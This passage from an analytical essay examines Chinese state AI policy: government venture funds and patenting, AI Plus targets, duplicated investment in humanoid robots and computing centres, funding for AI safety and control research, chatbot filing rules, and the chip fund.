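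The preprint *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* comes closer to a causal test. It covers start-ups outside the core AI industry that raised venture capital between 2010 and 2019. It pairs similar companies, one backed by government investors and the other by private investors, and compares how their patenting changed after the investment. The government-backed companies filed significantly more AI patents. The effect was stronger where state-owned firms dominated the local economy and weaker where corruption was higher.

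The corruption result is believable, since officials who choose companies for private reasons will choose worse ones. The patent result is weaker evidence of innovation. Local funds have to show their superiors achievements, and patents are easy to count, so the companies they invest in have reason to file more patents whether or not they invent more. The period studied also ends before large language models transformed the field.

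The newest policies have not been tested in this way. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Arcesati for the think tank MERICS, treats AI Plus targets such as 70 per cent adoption by 2027 as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Arcesati would judge the policy by output per worker in each industry, which seems right for a programme meant to raise productivity. CAICT's report offers only individual successes, such as a home appliance maker where software that sets up 85 moulding machines raised their overall efficiency by 30 per cent. Because CAICT collected these cases as success stories, they don't show how the average factory has done.

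### Plans or companies

The best argument that plans steer investment is how private investors behave. They were much more likely to follow a government fund into a company when the fund had invested directly than when it had invested through another fund. The effect was strongest for companies with little software to show. This suggests that investors saw the choice as a sign of official favour, which in China can bring contracts and protection from sudden rule changes. A plan without a budget can also steer investment by signalling official favour.

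Government venture funds favoured AI only slightly more than private funds did, putting 23 per cent of their money into AI companies against 21 per cent. They also spread their money more evenly across the country, with a larger share going to poorer inland regions. But Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong still account for more than 80 per cent of the AI industry, according to CAICT. The industry might have been even more concentrated without state investment, but universities, customers and experienced engineers evidently matter more to an AI company than where its investor is based.

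The timing also suggests that companies contributed more than the state. Governments set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but only 115 a year from 2019, when the plan was in full operation. Revenue from models and frameworks grew by 189 per cent in 2025, the year DeepSeek, which got its start from a hedge fund, made Chinese models famous. Chen attributes Chinese models' share of the world market to low prices and open-source releases. The companies themselves chose both, partly because they were competing with each other and short of chips.

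The two explanations fit different parts of the industry. In facial recognition, the state was the main customer and held the data, and its contribution is measurable. In language models, the state trained the engineers and paid for some early research at institutes like BAAI, but mostly became involved after the companies had succeeded.

### Duplication and idle computers

Arcesati notes that local governments short of cash are joining AI Plus while many AI companies struggle to make a profit. The governments' incentive is political, and Beraja, Peng and colleagues list competition among local officials as one cause of the rush to create funds, along with rules that are looser for funds than for other public spending.

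The crowding is clearest in robotics. By the end of 2025 Chinese companies had released more than 300 humanoid robot products, and the country had 30 completed training grounds where robots practise tasks such as carrying boxes. But CAICT reports that customers used humanoid robots mainly for teaching, research, performances and greeting visitors. That market cannot support 300 products, so most will probably disappear.

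Computing centres are the most expensive case. In early 2025, up to 80 per cent of newly built capacity was reportedly idle, but a year later there was a shortage. Rising demand helps to explain the change. CAICT forecast that customers of Chinese public clouds would use 2,000 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in 2025, up from 114 trillion in 2024. Some of the empty centres were therefore built ahead of demand and may since have filled. The small centres with mixed equipment are more likely to be a permanent loss.

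Revenue targets hide this kind of waste. Across China, revenue from AI infrastructure rose by 54 per cent in 2024, but Zhu and colleagues found that computing companies in one unnamed region lost money that year. Revenue across the region's core AI industry rose by 11.6 per cent while total profit fell by 2.1 per cent, so a mayor judged only on the size of the industry would report a good year. Zhu and colleagues blame heavy earlier spending on research, which may pay off later.

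Duplication has benefits when many companies make the same thing with their own money, because prices fall and weak companies close at their investors' expense. Public money weakens this market discipline, because a city has reasons to keep a favored local company open even when it is failing. No published figure seems to separate privately funded from publicly funded duplication, so the total cost of waste is unknown.

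### Did the emphasis on control change what developers do?

There is little sign that funding has shifted towards control over systems, meaning people's ability to direct and stop AI. The four tasks mainly about safe or controllable AI received an estimated 5.5 per cent of the AI megaproject's budget up to 2022, and no later share is public. Papers on frontier safety have multiplied since 2023, but so has research on the models themselves, so safety's share of research may not have grown.

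Control over effects has delayed companies somewhat, but the six-month wait for the chatbot rules in 2023 did no obvious lasting damage, since Chinese models were close to the frontier within two years. Filing has since become routine and applies only to services for the public. A laboratory can release a model's weights without opening a chatbot, and foreign users never see the filed version. The rules have probably led companies to put more effort into filtering data and preparing answers on Chinese politics, but no company publishes how much.

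Concern about jobs may be the next thing to slow the use of AI. Rai reports that the employment opinions of October 2026 call on departments to share data on the jobs that AI creates and destroys. If they do, researchers could finally compare places that slowed their use of AI with places that did not.

The state has committed far more money to control over supply than to safety research. The third phase of the state chip fund has 344 billion yuan, more than two thousand times the estimate for those four safety tasks, although the fund buys shares while a research programme gives grants. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan more in subsidies for chip companies. State data centres have had to buy Chinese chips, and developers have rewritten their models to run on them.

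CAICT judged some Chinese chips good enough for industrial use after finding that they could run DeepSeek's R1 almost as accurately as the Nvidia H800 chips in DeepSeek's own report. The comparison covered only accuracy in running a finished model, so a chip could pass while being slower and using more power. DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips for training in 2025 but went back to Nvidia's.
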